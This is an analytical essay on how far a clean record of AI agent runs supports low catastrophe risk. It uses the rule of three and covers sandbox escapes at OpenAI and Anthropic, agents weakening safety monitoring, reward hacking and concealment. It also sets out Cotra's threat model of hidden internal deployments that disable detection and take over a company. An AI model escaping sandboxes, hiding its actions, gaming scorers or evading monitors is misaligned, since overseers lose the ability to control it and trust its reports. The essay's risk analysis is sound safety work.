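Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how likely a disaster could still be when none has occurred so far. If *n* independent trials pass without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on its probability per trial is about 3/*n*. A thousand such trials put the bound at about 0.3%. The rule follows from the chance of getting through all *n* trials without a disaster, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if each trial has disaster probability *p*. The bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*pn*), which equals 0.05 when *pn* is about 3.

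The rule gives a bound of about 1 in 160 million for Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, none of which is known to have involved a national-scale incident. This bound has the same denominator problem as before. A more relevant rate is how often an agent that has already escaped goes on to cause a disaster. If there had been 30 independent escapes and none had led to a disaster, the bound would be about 10% per escape. That figure is not an estimate of the risk, but it shows that a few dozen lucky or harmless escapes can't rule out a fairly high one.

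The rule also requires independent trials. Suppose a million runs come in 100 batches of 10,000, and the runs in each batch share a model, a network and any setup mistakes. If the runs in a batch either all succeed or all fail, there are only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3% per batch instead of 3 per million runs. For a company that launches 100 such batches a year, a clean record would then be consistent with an average of up to three disasters a year.

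The length of the record isn't reassuring either. Anthropic's oldest known case dates from January 2026, about eleven months ago. With no disasters in that time, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about one every four months. There are good reasons to think the true rate is much lower, such as the narrow aims of the agents so far.

The most serious problem may be that the rule assumes *p* stays the same, while developers replace their models every few months. There are only about three months of experience with a model at OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. Years of safe runs by weaker models put an upper limit on the estimated risk from those models only.

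Newer models are sometimes better. In Anthropic's tests, misuse fell from 25.8% to 1.6% or less, at least a 16-fold improvement. But running 16 times as many agents, or a 16-fold increase in the harm from each failure, would cancel out a 16-fold improvement. Progress is also uneven. Mythos 5 was a step backwards, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal the problem. When the company replayed part of the internal research model's attack with Claude Opus 5, a newer model, Opus 5 backed off even less often than the original had.

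Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the recent incidents had made the company less certain. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low". These ratings cover more than cyber incidents, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping them low, but the direction of the change seems right. The incidents showed that companies had less reason for confidence than they thought, though not that a catastrophe was likely.

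### Warning shot or passing problem

If the sceptics are right, incidents should become rarer and milder as companies isolate their tests properly, and those that remain should come from obvious mistakes. Axios reports that some people at OpenAI expect this and see the Hugging Face incident as a one-off, caused by an unreleased model and an unusual kind of test. Other executives and safety researchers doubt that companies can anticipate every way round their controls.

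An early test of this prediction came on 20 September, when another OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox. According to Parekh, monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but staff did not stop the training run for two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July. The result was mixed. Detection was far quicker than in July, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still called the Hugging Face incident the most severe. But the agent escaped despite the new controls, and staff took much longer to act than the half hour that OpenAI's August rules allow for confirming or dismissing an alert.

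Ajeya Cotra of METR considers the Hugging Face intrusion a major warning shot, and possibly the last clear one. In her personal view, what matters is how quickly behaviour had changed. Six months earlier, a typical publicly known case of reward hacking involved one agent editing a test or reading an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked on projects that outlasted individual agents, and some took risks for the group or tried to hide what they had done.

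Cotra thinks another jump of that size could give agents a strong motive to set up a hidden deployment, meaning copies that keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. In late August, she expected frontier agents to be capable of this within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She thinks the deployment could plausibly then disable the systems meant to detect it, recruit newer models and eventually take control of the company. Cotra later clarified that the six-month estimate applied only to the ability to set up a hidden deployment, after some readers took it as a forecast of an AI takeover.

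The later steps are much more speculative because they require a company to keep supplying computing power, hand over more of its work and fail to notice for a long time. The trend also rests on only two points, and the July agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not their human overseers. However, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened its safety monitoring, which is closer to what Cotra fears than to a badly configured sandbox, even if the agents meant no harm.

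The two views lead to different predictions about the incidents that people discover. If Cotra is right, these will involve more cooperation, last longer and include more serious attempts at concealment, even in well-isolated environments. A year with few discoveries would be harder to interpret, because a sceptic would see it as proof that the fixes had worked, while Cotra could reply that the agents had become better at hiding. Regular searches by outsiders with full access to transcripts would help to settle this, because finding few incidents would then be better evidence that few had happened.

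The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes a position between these two. It predicts more such incidents, because complex systems inevitably fail, and argues that society should welcome the chance to learn from mild ones. It compares the events of July 2026 with the Morris worm of 1988, which a graduate student released to measure the size of the early internet. The worm led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, which coordinates responses to attacks. The team began with four part-time workers, and an international network of similar groups took more than a decade to build.

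The comparison is less comforting than the think tank intends. Much like the agents in 2026, the student had a narrow aim and apparently meant no harm, but a bug caused the worm to disable about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time.
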